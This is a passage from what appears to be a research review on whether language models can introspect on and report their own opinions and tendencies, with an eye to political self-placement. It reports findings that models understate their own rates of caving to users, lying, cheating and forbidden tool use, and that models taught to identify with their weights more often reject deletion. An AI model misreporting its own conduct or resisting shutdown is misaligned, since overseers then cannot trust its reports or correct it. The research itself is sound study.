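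| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

The advantage holds in both directions, so it can't come from one model being more capable. More examples didn't close the gap either, since GPT-4o stopped getting better at predicting Llama after about 10,000. But for GPT-3.5, the advantage was only 0.8 percentage points.

The trained models also learned something about how often they gave each response, although their training examples included only the most likely one. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should then predict a 70% chance that its answer's second letter is "a". On questions about animals, Llama's predicted frequencies were off by 23.0 points on average before training and 8.7 after. Training one model on another's answers reduced the error only to 21.3. This is encouraging for self-placement, because a model asked for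 its position often gives a spread of answers rather than a single one.

Binder and colleagues also tested whether changing a model's behaviour would change its predictions. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed its responses to other prompts. For example, it had previously continued a list of countries with "Somalia" but now wrote "China". The new training included no hypothetical questions, so a model that relied on remembered facts about itself would still predict "o" as the second letter of its response instead of "h". On prompts where the response had changed, 35.4% of the fine-tuned model's predictions matched its new behaviour and 21.7% matched the old, so the predictions had partly followed the change, but most were still wrong.

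Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves, first working out what they would say and then, later in the same computation, extracting the property they were asked about. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. Self-simulation would explain why the method failed for long responses like these, since a network may be able to compute a single word internally before it answers, but probably not a whole page.

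The advantage also disappeared in a test of sycophancy, where a model had to predict whether it would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, reached 76.5%. This matters because many models' political answers depend on who is asking. If a user asks a chatbot whether it would have answered a conservative differently, its reply may be no more accurate than an outsider's guess.

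Training can still make models better at predicting how a change to the prompt would affect them. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, took surprising responses to real users' prompts and tested which edits to the prompt made them go away. Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a small computer function in 26 of 30 responses, but in one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then trained models to predict whether a particular edit would change their own behaviour. The trained models did substantially better than untrained ones, even on prompts from a source not used in training. Karvonen and colleagues do not attribute this to introspection, and the improvement alone doesn't show privileged access.

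### Grammar, temperature and untrained models

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that Llama and GPT-4o are too different for a fair comparison. A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so its statements may match its own behaviour best even if it has no special access to that behaviour. The ideal comparison is with a nearly identical model, such as one that differs only in its random initial weights.

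They tested 21 open models without any extra training. Each item was a pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and they measured which of the two a model was more likely to produce:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The researchers then asked the model which sentence was better English and calculated a stated preference from the probabilities of its two possible replies. A model with privileged access should describe its own direct preferences better than those of a nearly identical model. The models showed no such advantage, either in judging grammar or in choosing the next word of a text. The result was the same for sequences of random words, where there is no correct choice that all models could have learned. On the grammar questions on which the models disagreed, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even when both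 came from the same model.

This evidence against self-prediction is weaker than it may appear. "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" is a question about English, and a model can answer it well without predicting what it would write itself. The comparison with a near-twin could also easily miss a weak effect, because a model whose answers only faintly reflected its own preferences would describe a near-twin almost as well as itself. The low correlation is a more serious problem for self-prediction, because it means these models' answers about sentences poorly predicted what they would produce, whether or not another model could have done better.

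A second dispute concerns temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) describe a model that wrote a short sentence about elephants and then correctly inferred from it whether its temperature was high or low. They regard this as a minimal example of introspection.

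Song, Lederman and colleagues repeated the test with four models and varied the kind of sentence. Whatever the real temperature was, the models nearly always reported a high one after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a "factual" sentence. They were no more accurate about their own sentences than about other models', and no better than chance at either. But temperature takes effect only after the network has computed the probabilities of the possible words, so there may be nothing inside the network to report. An opinion is different, because the network does compute how likely it is to agree or disagree.

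Some newer models may predict themselves without special training. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave models four kinds of task, such as naming the seventh word of a response they had not yet written. Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. However, the study did not control for how similar the models were, so Song, Mahowald and Hu's objection applies to it too.

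Another of their tasks used ethical dilemmas. They had a model reason through each dilemma ten times to find its usual choice, then asked it to predict that choice without reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions matched its reasoned choices more closely than its answers did when it was asked to decide immediately. This would be useful in self-placement, where a model may need to report a considered answer quickly. But the wording of the question may simply have led the model to consider the dilemma more carefully. In a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a prediction spread attention more widely over the text of the dilemma, which fits this explanation.

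### Knowing when it is right

A self-placement should come with a degree of confidence, so it also matters whether a model can predict its own correctness better than another model can. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from exam questions alone, whether Llama would answer them correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. When the models were also given Llama's answers, Qwen predicted more accurately than Llama, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly itself.

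For predicting whether a model would answer correctly, a record of past performance was more useful than being that model. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model on the successes and failures of eight models. On average, it predicted their correctness 2.2 percentage points more accurately than versions of the small model that were each trained on only one model's record.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that tests like this can hide privileged access. The same questions tend to be hard for different models. Pairs of the three models they studied were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A model can therefore predict quite well whether another model will be right, using only signs of whether it would be right itself.

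To get around this, Ashuach and colleagues looked at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either that model's internal activity while reading the question or another model's. Using the model's own activity gave the classifiers a small advantage, about 5%, on factual questions and none on mathematics. The researchers did not ask the models to report this information, so it is unclear whether they could.

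The same problem would affect tests of whether a model can predict its own opinions. Most leading models lean left, so one could predict another's answers to many political questions by giving its own. To find out whether a model predicts its own opinions better than another model can, testers need questions on which the models disagree, such as those about abortion or policing.

### Sensing an inserted concept

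Another way to test introspection is to change something inside a model and test whether it can report the change. Lindsey (2026) did this with several Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. A model computes lists of numbers called activations as it processes text. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern that represents dust. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might insert a "thought" into its processing, added the pattern to its activations and asked what it detected.

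A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected something, named the right concept and reported the detection before writing the inserted word. The last condition stops a model from working out the concept by reading its own output. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion. Inserting concepts didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the success rate. In one of the obvious failures, with "ocean" inserted, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

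The successes are harder to interpret. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can detect an insertion without being able to identify it. When they name the wrong concept, they most often guess "apple". Their correct answers may occur because the inserted pattern makes them more likely to mention that concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also finds that detecting an insertion and identifying it rely on separate mechanisms.

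Singh and colleagues question whether models detect insertions specifically. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had detected real insertions better than chance, often reported an insertion in these trials too. When the models could choose between an insertion, a manipulated prompt and nothing unusual, neither could reliably tell an insertion from a manipulated prompt, so they may have noticed only that something was odd.

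Locating a disturbance may be easier still. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine short sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them and asked which one. The fully pretrained model chose correctly 89.6% of the time when the disturbance came at the start of the network, but only 37.7% of the time when it came a few layers later. A simple classifier could identify the sentence from the activations 99.1% of the time when the disturbance came at the start. Even in a network with random weights, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The disturbance leaves such an obvious trace that a model could report its location without any broader ability to examine itself.

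Even perfect detection of inserted concepts would reveal little about whether a model knows its own opinions. An inserted concept is present in the activations when the model answers, but a view on immigration is a tendency to answer certain questions in a certain way, and it need not be active while the model is discussing something else. To report that view, the model has to work out what it would say if asked, which is the task Binder and colleagues set.

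In another experiment, closer to self-knowledge about answers, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's response and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. But if Lindsey also inserted the concept of bread into the activations from before that response, the model tended to accept the word as its own. It seems to have checked the word against some trace of what it had been about to say. That ability could help a model recognize whether an opinion earlier in a conversation was its own, but it wouldn't help the model predict an answer it hasn't begun to form.

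### Correct reports with the wrong cause

A self-report may be accurate even though the state it describes has no influence on it, which researchers call *causal bypass*. Tang, Kim and colleagues demonstrated this in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (October 2026) by training small models to report how active one of their own neurons was when they read a particular word. After ordinary training, the reports closely matched the neuron's activity on new text.

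They then changed the neuron's value while the model was running. If the reports had depended on the neuron, they would have matched the new value. For neurons in the later layers, the reports mostly did not match it, except when the word came at the end of the text. The models had apparently learned to estimate the neuron's activity from other signals that usually accompany it.

Tang and colleagues reduced the problem by also replacing the neuron's value during training and requiring the model to report the replacement. In simplified form, the training minimizes

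w × (error on natural values) + (1 − w) × (error on replaced values) + β × (drift from the original model)

where w sets the balance between the two kinds of error and β limits how much the model changes in other ways. The new reports followed replaced values much better and were at least as accurate on natural ones. The benefit was greatest on text unlike the training data, such as Bengali. However, the skill didn't carry over to neurons that the model had not trained on.

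An opinion is far more complex than a neuron, but a report about either can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model infers that it somewhat agrees with a statement because most assistants do. Its report is correct until retraining makes the model disagree. To catch this, a tester has to change the model's position and check whether the report changes with it. Binder and colleagues' experiment with Claude's answers was a rough version of this check, less precise than replacing one neuron's value because retraining changes many things in a model at once.

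### From one prediction to a self-placement

A model's answers to survey questions should be among the easier things for it to predict, because they are often a single letter. If the model can write before it replies, it can answer the survey question instead of predicting its answer, then compare that answer with its estimate of the population. The comparison could still be wrong, but it would use an answer the model had actually given.

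However, that answer applies only to the current conversation. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, one sentence identifying the user as a conservative Republican moved the models' answers well to the right. If such a user asks where the model stands, the model has to predict what it would have said without that sentence in order to report its usual position. Karvonen and colleagues studied a similar task, predicting the effects of prompt edits, and found that models did it substantially better after training.

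A single simulated answer can also give the wrong percentile if the model's answers vary. The model from the earlier example, which mostly says "somewhat agree" but sometimes "somewhat disagree", stands at about the 45th percentile in the invented country A. If it predicts only its most likely answer, it will place itself at the 55th. To place itself correctly, it needs to predict how often it gives each answer. After training, Llama did this fairly well for the names of animals.

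Users also ask broader questions, such as whether a model is more liberal than most Canadians. To answer by simulation, the model would have to work through dozens of issues and add up the results, and Binder and colleagues' models failed to predict even something as short as a film review. A model could first answer a full questionnaire in writing, but in an ordinary chat it will probably rely on a general description of itself. Such descriptions may draw little on privileged access. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a model given a record of its own past behaviour predicted its behaviour less well than another model given the same record.

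## Whether a model can describe its general tendencies

A model that tells a user "I am to the left of most Americans" is describing a *tendency*, which is what it usually does across many situations. A tendency is harder for the model to know than its next answer. When the model reads a question about rent control, its network computes a leaning towards one of the options, which the model may be able to report. But no single pass through the network computes its average leaning over fifty questions, so the model will usually rely on a general description of itself. Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar draw this distinction in *Strangers to Themselves*, the main test of whether such descriptions are accurate.

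### Predicting rates of behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar compared fifteen ways of predicting models' behaviour, ranging from asking the model itself to not consulting it at all. Their nine evaluations measure how often models do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objects, lie under pressure, pick a wrong exam answer that earns more points, or break an airline's rules while working as its booking agent. They tested six small or mid-sized models and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), drawn from six labs. Each leading model was tested once with reasoning and once without, which made twelve entries in total.

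In the test of giving in to users, a model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in each of many school and university subjects, and after each answer a user insists that a different option is correct. The model's rate for a subject is the share of its correct answers that it abandons. In a separate conversation, the researchers describe the situation and ask the model how many times out of 100 it would change its answer. They calculate the correlation between predicted and measured rates across the subjects. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores zero, because its predictions don't identify the subjects where it is more likely to give in. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject.

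Twenty questions give only a rough measure of a rate, so even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1. Blandfort and Pawar therefore calculate a *noise ceiling*, the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could expect. They simulate repeated measurements of the same behaviour and find their reliability, which is how well one set of measurements correlates with another. Then

noise ceiling = √reliability

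With a reliability of 0.64, the highest correlation a prediction can be expected to reach is 0.8, so a correlation of 0.24 is 30% of the maximum. The researchers dropped any combination of model and evaluation with a reliability below 0.5. Without this step, a low score could mean that models can't describe their own tendencies or that the test was too noisy to tell.

### The model itself or assistants in general

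Blandfort and Pawar use a *generic-subject control* to separate a model's knowledge of itself from its knowledge of AI assistants in general. They give the model the same information and ask the same question, but about "capable AI agents in general". They also check how well other models' answers about themselves predict the tested model's behaviour.

| What the model sees | Its answer about itself | Its answer about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves, averaged |
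|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

When models were given only a description, their reports about themselves had almost no predictive value. They did better (+0.22) when asked which of two situations would make them more likely to act in a certain way, perhaps because they didn't have to acknowledge how often they act that way. Showing them the exact test questions helped most, but the predictions were no better when the question was about the model itself than when it was about AI agents in general. The general question did better by 0.03, which is well within the margin of error.

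Other models' answers did better still, though this comparison slightly favours them because averaging several models' answers reduces random error. A fairer check compares each model's individual answers with the behaviour of every model in turn. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at +0.25 with other models' behaviour. The difference of 0.02 reflects what models know about themselves beyond what they know about each other, and it is too small to mean much.

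The best predictor did not involve asking anyone. The average measured behaviour of the other models, which Blandfort and Pawar call the cross-model mean, correlated at +0.53 with the behaviour of the model under test. This also shows that models often behave alike, and where they do, there is little self-knowledge to find. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that it accounts for, so the researchers estimate how much of a model's reliable behaviour is its own as

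model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with the cross-model mean / noise ceiling)²

The share is only about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because all the models find the same subjects hard, so failing to find self-knowledge there is only weak evidence that the models lack it. The share is close to 1 for breaking the airline's rules, but the models saw only the start of a long exchange, and their predictions may be poor just because long conversations are hard to forecast.

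The most informative case is a test of demographic bias, in which models decide whether to grant people things such as loans or parole. About three quarters of the reliable variation was specific to the model, and the models could see everything relevant to the decisions. Still, their predictions about themselves did no better (+0.26) than their predictions about AI agents in general (+0.26). These predictions contained some information that the cross-model mean lacked, with a correlation of +0.15 after controlling for that mean, but a careful reader of the test questions might have supplied the same information.

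Having a record of its own behaviour doesn't give a model an advantage either. A separate model made better predictions from the same records (+0.28 against +0.19), but it may have been better at reading them. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also had six models read each other's records. Models did no better with their own record (+0.24) than with another model's (+0.25).

A test could easily appear to measure self-knowledge when it measures something else. In a preliminary analysis, models saw exam questions and predicted how well a different, named model would do on them. Their predictions matched their own results (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). Apparently, reading the questions led the models to work out answers, which affected their predictions no matter which model they were about. A model that sees specific questions can therefore draw on its own processing, much like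 the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues proposed, without knowing anything about its tendencies.

### Flattering answers

Asking about "you" made the predictions more flattering to the model but no more specific to it. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that had seen only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. With the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, models predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, so it is somewhat weaker evidence than the correlations, most of which they had committed to testing in advance.

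One evaluation measures whether a model uses a forbidden tool as a task puts it under growing pressure. Every model the researchers asked directly said it would never use the tool in any of the situations, and on average the models understated the real rate by 42 percentage points. When asked about AI agents in general, the same models gave answers that varied with the situation.

Part of the reason may be that a model asked what it would do tends to state a rule, such as "I would not", whereas a model asked about assistants in general estimates a frequency. In a version of the experiment where only the subject of the final question changed, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of those about AI agents.

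A more flattering answer can be more accurate. On the exam where wrong answers could earn more points, models overestimated how often AI agents would cheat by 31 percentage points but underestimated their own cheating by only 2. But across all nine evaluations, models' answers about themselves were 19 percentage points too low on average, while their answers about AI agents were 7 too low.

For political opinions, it is less obvious which answer would make a model look good. Developers generally want their models to be even-handed, so the most likely distortion is that a model describes itself as closer to the centre than it is. Blandfort and Pawar did not test whether models do this.

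### Larger models

Stronger models were not detectably better at describing themselves. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the leading models' self-reports scored only 0.02 higher than the smaller models' when both worked from a description rather than the exact questions. When the leading models saw the exact questions, they predicted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. Letting them reason first helped two of the three, but it also improved their predictions about AI agents in general.

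The margin of error on the difference runs from −0.12 to +0.17, which leaves room for a modest effect. Across all twelve entries, those with higher exam scores also tended to describe themselves more accurately (a correlation of 0.48). A trend that strong would arise by chance about one time in eight. Scoring by correlation also gives no credit to a model that correctly says it would never do something. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 took no harmful action in any of the scenarios about blackmail, leaking secrets and letting someone die, so Blandfort and Pawar had to leave them out of that comparison.

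The researchers collected their data between June and August 2026, so stronger models released since could do better. Later work doesn't yet settle this, because the October 2026 study discussed below used older models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

### From conduct to opinions

None of the nine evaluations covers survey opinions, which could be easier for a model to describe. Political views tend to go together, so a model that knows it leans left on healthcare can make a reasonable guess about its views on immigration. Journalists and researchers have also written about the politics of chatbots, and models may have been trained on that writing. But a model that relies on what it has learned about chatbots in general would say that it leans left, which would be correct for most leading models but wrong for Mistral Large on policing.

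The main score also measures something slightly different from what a self-placement needs. It measures whether a model can tell in which situations it is more likely to misbehave, whereas "I am to the left of most Americans" is a claim about an overall level. A model could get the level right without being able to say on which issues it is furthest left. But asking the model about itself gained little on levels too, judging by the size of the errors. Reports from a description were off by 25 points on average when they were about the model itself and by 27 when they were about AI agents in general, while the cross-model mean was off by 18.

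Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, comes closer to the question of relative position by comparing models with one another. The study tests, for example, whether models that describe themselves as more cautious also behave more cautiously. Kocielnik and colleagues had suggested that human personality questionnaires were poorly suited to this, so Contreras wrote 300 new items about habits on which chatbots differ, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the answers grouped into five traits. Then 151 people rated samples of the models' ordinary replies on the same traits.

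The models described themselves very consistently, but their self-descriptions barely correlated with people's ratings of them (average correlation 0.09, margin of error −0.07 to 0.18). The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so noise in them doesn't explain the weak relationship. Raters agreed most about how guarded the models were, yet the correlation for that trait was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded.

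Models described only their wordiness fairly accurately (0.40), though with 25 models even that result could be chance, and it depended on who judged. Models that described themselves as more wordy did not write noticeably longer replies (0.12), so people probably noticed unrequested additions rather than length.

Contreras also had three language models rate the replies. On responsiveness, meaning how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the language models' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. The difference is barely statistically significant, and Contreras had several chances to find one. Still, it is a reason not to let one language model judge whether another has described itself correctly, because both models' answers may reflect the same idea of a good assistant.

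### Models that can name a trained behaviour

The evidence for self-knowledge is better when researchers train a new tendency into a model. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a model trained on insecure code could then state, "The code I write is insecure." Others trained to make risky decisions could also describe what they had learned. To do this, the models must somehow have connected the examples with the word "I".

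Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether such self-descriptions also change when the behaviour changes back. Training a model on certain narrow faults, such as wrong trivia answers or insecure code, can make it harmful in general. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 this way, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' replies were and had the models rate themselves, for instance as good or evil. One of the four rating methods was indirect and required the model to answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for a trait.

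| Stage of training | Measured harmfulness (0 to 1) | Self-assessed harmfulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After retraining on correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After retraining on secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The self-assessments rose and fell with the behaviour, with a rank correlation of 0.79 across the 15 versions. The trivia models are weaker evidence than they look. A model trained to give wrong answers might call itself evil simply because that is the wrong answer. This can't explain why the code models' self-assessments also rose, since those models had learned to write bad code, not to answer questions incorrectly.

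After retraining on correct trivia answers, the models described themselves as nearly harmless, though their replies were still fairly harmful. The two smaller models accounted for most of this gap. An auditor who relied on self-reports would have concluded that the problem was almost solved. Vaugrante and colleagues also included no generic-subject control in their benchmarks, so the harmful models may have learned to describe all AI systems as harmful, not just themselves.

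*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a rank-1 adapter, the simplest possible add-on to a model's weights, was enough to produce this kind of self-awareness. Adding a single fixed pattern to the model's activations reproduced the full effect on behaviour. The internal patterns differed between kinds of behaviour, which suggests that the models had not gained a general ability to observe themselves.

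This may explain why fine-tuned models seem able to describe their own tendencies while ordinary ones don't. A single strong influence in training could change both what a model does and what it says about itself, without the model examining its own behavior. The tendencies in Blandfort and Pawar's tests come from the whole of a model's training and vary from one situation to the next, so there is no such influence for the model's self-descriptions to reflect.

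If this explanation is right, a model fine-tuned to favour one party might well report that it does, which would help an auditor looking for a deliberate, one-sided change. The lean that Liu, Xu and colleagues' smaller models picked up from a teacher model would be a harder test, because it was a by-product of other training. Even an accurate report of a left lean would only partly locate a model's views, since the 55th and 85th percentiles could both count as left of most people.

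### Whether a self-description captures a model's choices

If a model's description of itself contains information about its preferences, another model should be able to use it to make the same choices. Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) tested this with ten models in *The Quine Test*. Each model wrote descriptions of itself of about 100, 500 and 2,000 words. The researchers then put a description in another model's instructions and asked it 110 questions with two options each, chosen because models answer them differently. For example, one question was whether a nation should put its own poorest citizens first or send aid wherever the need is greatest.

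They measured how closely two models' choices matched with a fidelity score,

fidelity = 1 − average Jensen–Shannon divergence

where the divergence for a question is 0 if both models choose each option equally often and 1 if they always choose opposite options. If one model always picks the first option and the other picks it half the time, the divergence is 0.31 and the fidelity 0.69. A model asked the same questions twice matched itself at 0.979. Different models matched each other at 0.892 before reading anything.

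After reading another model's 500-word description of itself, models scored 0.875 at matching the author's answers, slightly worse than before. Longer descriptions didn't help, nor did telling authors what the text was for or telling readers to answer as the author would. Babu and colleagues ruled out an average gain as small as 0.01 in every version that put a self-description in the instructions. Readers changed their answers, but mostly in directions unrelated to the author. When authors read their own descriptions, their agreement with their usual choices also fell, from 0.979 to 0.918.

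Two further experiments show that the method can detect a useful description. When the instructions listed the author's actual answers, the match between readers and the author rose from 0.863 to 0.960 in the first group of three models. In the other experiment, the researchers gave a model a short policy, such as favouring caution and putting humans first, and asked it to describe itself while following that policy. Other models that read this description moved towards the author's choices by 0.185, almost as much as models that read the policy itself (0.198).

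Models can follow a written description of preferences. They can also write a useful one when their preferences come from text they are given, but they did not manage this for preferences that came from training. This may matter for chatbots that businesses set up with a particular character. A chatbot instructed to take a conservative view should be able to report that view more reliably than it could describe its default position. However, Babu and colleagues caution that the two cases also differ in other ways, including how much closer the readers could get to the author's preferences.

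A description that fails this test can still be true. "I value honesty and try to see both sides" may be true of the model that wrote it but useless for predicting its choices, because it is equally true of every other model. This fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that self-descriptions mostly describe assistants in general. It also suggests that open-ended essays are a hard test of political self-knowledge, since "I am to the left of most Americans" is much more specific than what a model writes when asked to describe itself.

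### How training shapes what models say about themselves

Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* that post-training affects a model's descriptions of itself in two ways. The first, which they call persona installation, gives the model a warm and engaged character to describe. The second, attribution gating, discourages it from attributing certain things to itself, such as distress, loss of control or a desire for power, although it will readily attribute them to people.

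In a test of the theory, 206 open models answered a 48-item questionnaire, with half the items on each kind of content. The sample included 67 pairs of versions of the same model, one from before post-training and one from after. Scores for warmth and meaning rose in 62 of the pairs, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average change was positive for all 11 developers. This is strong evidence for the first process, although some of the rise could come from a difference in format, since the earlier versions can't chat and had to answer in another way.

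The evidence for gating is more mixed. Post-training barely changed the average score for distress and similar items (+0.04), but scores rose sharply for some developers' models and fell sharply for others. Larger post-trained models made fewer such claims (a correlation of −0.42 with size), while size made no difference before post-training. Plisiecki and colleagues had not predicted this pattern and say it needs confirming on new models.

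The clearest sign of gating is the difference between models' answers about themselves and their answers about people. In an earlier set of 41 models, the quarter that claimed the least distress scored 0.19 when answering as themselves but 0.47 when answering as a typical person. The quarter that claimed the most scored 0.54 as themselves and 0.58 as a typical person. One version of Qwen3.5 fell from 0.47 to 0.08 on these items during post-training. Such a model can clearly produce the content and leaves it out only when describing itself.

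Blandfort and Pawar's models similarly gave a flat denial that they would misuse a tool, but their estimates for AI agents in general varied with the situation, though these were also much too low. Both results suggest that a self-description is partly a trained response, which can change while the behaviour it is supposed to describe stays the same. Changing how a model sees itself can also change its behaviour. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) found that models taught to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to delete them.

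The two-process theory is about feelings and character, and Plisiecki and colleagues did not ask about politics. But developers also train models to be careful about claiming political views, which could produce a similar result. Muse Glimmer 30B takes strong positions on policy only when it has to choose. If it told a user that it had no political leaning, the statement would probably reflect how its developer trained it to talk about itself. The user would learn more about its views from its answers to a few specific questions.

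## Errors in comparing one's own view with other people's

To estimate its percentile, a model has to compare its own view with other people's, whether it takes that view from a general description of itself or from its answer to one question. Mistakes about its own view and about the public's views both affect the estimate, and they can add up or cancel out.

### Two errors in one number

Let x be the model's real answer to a question and F(x) the percentile position of that answer in a population. A hat marks a belief: x̂ is the answer the model thinks it gives, and F̂ is its idea of where each answer falls. A model that puts the two together correctly reports F̂(x̂), so its error is

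F̂(x̂) − F(x) = [F̂(x̂) − F(x̂)] + [F(x̂) − F(x)]

Here F̂(x̂) − F(x̂) is the error about the population, and F(x̂) − F(x) is the error about the model itself.

The model in the earlier example answers "somewhat agree", which puts it at the 80th percentile in the invented country B, but it predicts that it answers "somewhat disagree", which would put it at the 55th. That mistake alone makes its estimated percentile 25 points too low. The total error also depends on its estimate of how answers are distributed in the country. The table lists the share of people giving each answer, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

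| Believed split in country B | Reported percentile | Error about the population | Error about itself | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40/30/20/10 (correct) | 55 | 0 | −25 | −25 |
| 20/30/30/20 | 35 | −20 | −25 | −45 |
| 60/30/7/3 | 75 | +20 | −25 | −5 |

The model with the last set of beliefs is wrong about both itself and the country, yet its estimate of where it stands is much closer than that of the model whose beliefs about the country are perfectly accurate. Correcting only one of its errors would make it less accurate. If its belief about its own answer were corrected to "somewhat agree" but its estimate of the country stayed the same, it would report 93.5 instead of 75, and its error would grow from 5 points to 13.5.

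The sizes of the two errors depend on where the tester measures them. For the model that believes the split is 20/30/30/20, measuring the population error at the model's real answer gives −15 for the population and −30 for the model. The total is still −45, but a tester who wants to say which error is larger has to choose one way of measuring and use it throughout.

The formula also assumes that the model combines its beliefs consistently, which it may not do. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026) had models judge political parties' positions on issues. When the models placed one party on a four-level scale, they were exactly right 22.4% of the time, whereas always answering "not a stated priority" would have scored 37.9%. They did better than the baseline at comparing parties, but their answers about which party came highest matched the order implied by their own placements only 86% of the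 time. When the researchers put the correct values in the prompt, placement accuracy rose to 95.6% and consistency to 97%.

By analogy, a model's claim to be left of most Canadians may deserve more trust than its claim to be at the 23rd percentile, and giving it the survey table should remove much of the difficulty. But the evidence for preferring comparisons is weak. In the 36 cases where the placements implied an order, direct comparison was right 60% of the time and the implied order 53%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

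### The false consensus effect

In people, the two errors are not independent, because people's beliefs about others' views depend partly on their own. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, gave each of 320 Stanford students one of four short stories that ended in a choice. In one, a film crew has recorded the reader praising a supermarket and asks the reader to sign a release so the film can be used in a commercial. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would sign, then said whether they would sign themselves. Those who would sign estimated that 75.6% of their peers would too, while those who would refuse estimated that 57.3% would sign. Across the four stories, the gap averaged 17.2 percentage points.

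The *false consensus effect* is the tendency of people to think their own choice is more common than people who chose differently think it is. They need not believe that they are in the majority. Ross and colleagues give the example of someone who would walk a tightrope between two skyscrapers and knows that few others would, but still considers that choice less odd than other people do.

Many later descriptions of the false consensus effect are looser. *False Consensus Effect*, a textbook chapter by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, defines it as overestimating how many people share one's views. The 1977 results don't always fit that definition. In a story about coursework, 80% of the students preferred to write a paper alone, but they guessed that only 67.4% of their peers would agree, so they underestimated their support. The 20% who preferred to work in a group guessed that 54.1% shared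 their preference. The effect is still there, since the majority's estimate of how many would choose to write alone (67.4%) is well above the minority's (45.9%). A test for models has to make the same comparison, because checking only whether a model overestimates its support could miss the effect.

Ambiguous questions may be part of the cause. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* found a larger false consensus effect on questions that people could interpret in several ways, and people who chose different answers tended to have understood the options differently. A model could make the same mistake with a vague survey question. If it reads "respect for authority" as obedience to the government, it will use that reading both in its own answer and in its estimate of what Egyptians think, even if Egyptians understand the phrase differently.

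### When one's own view is fair evidence

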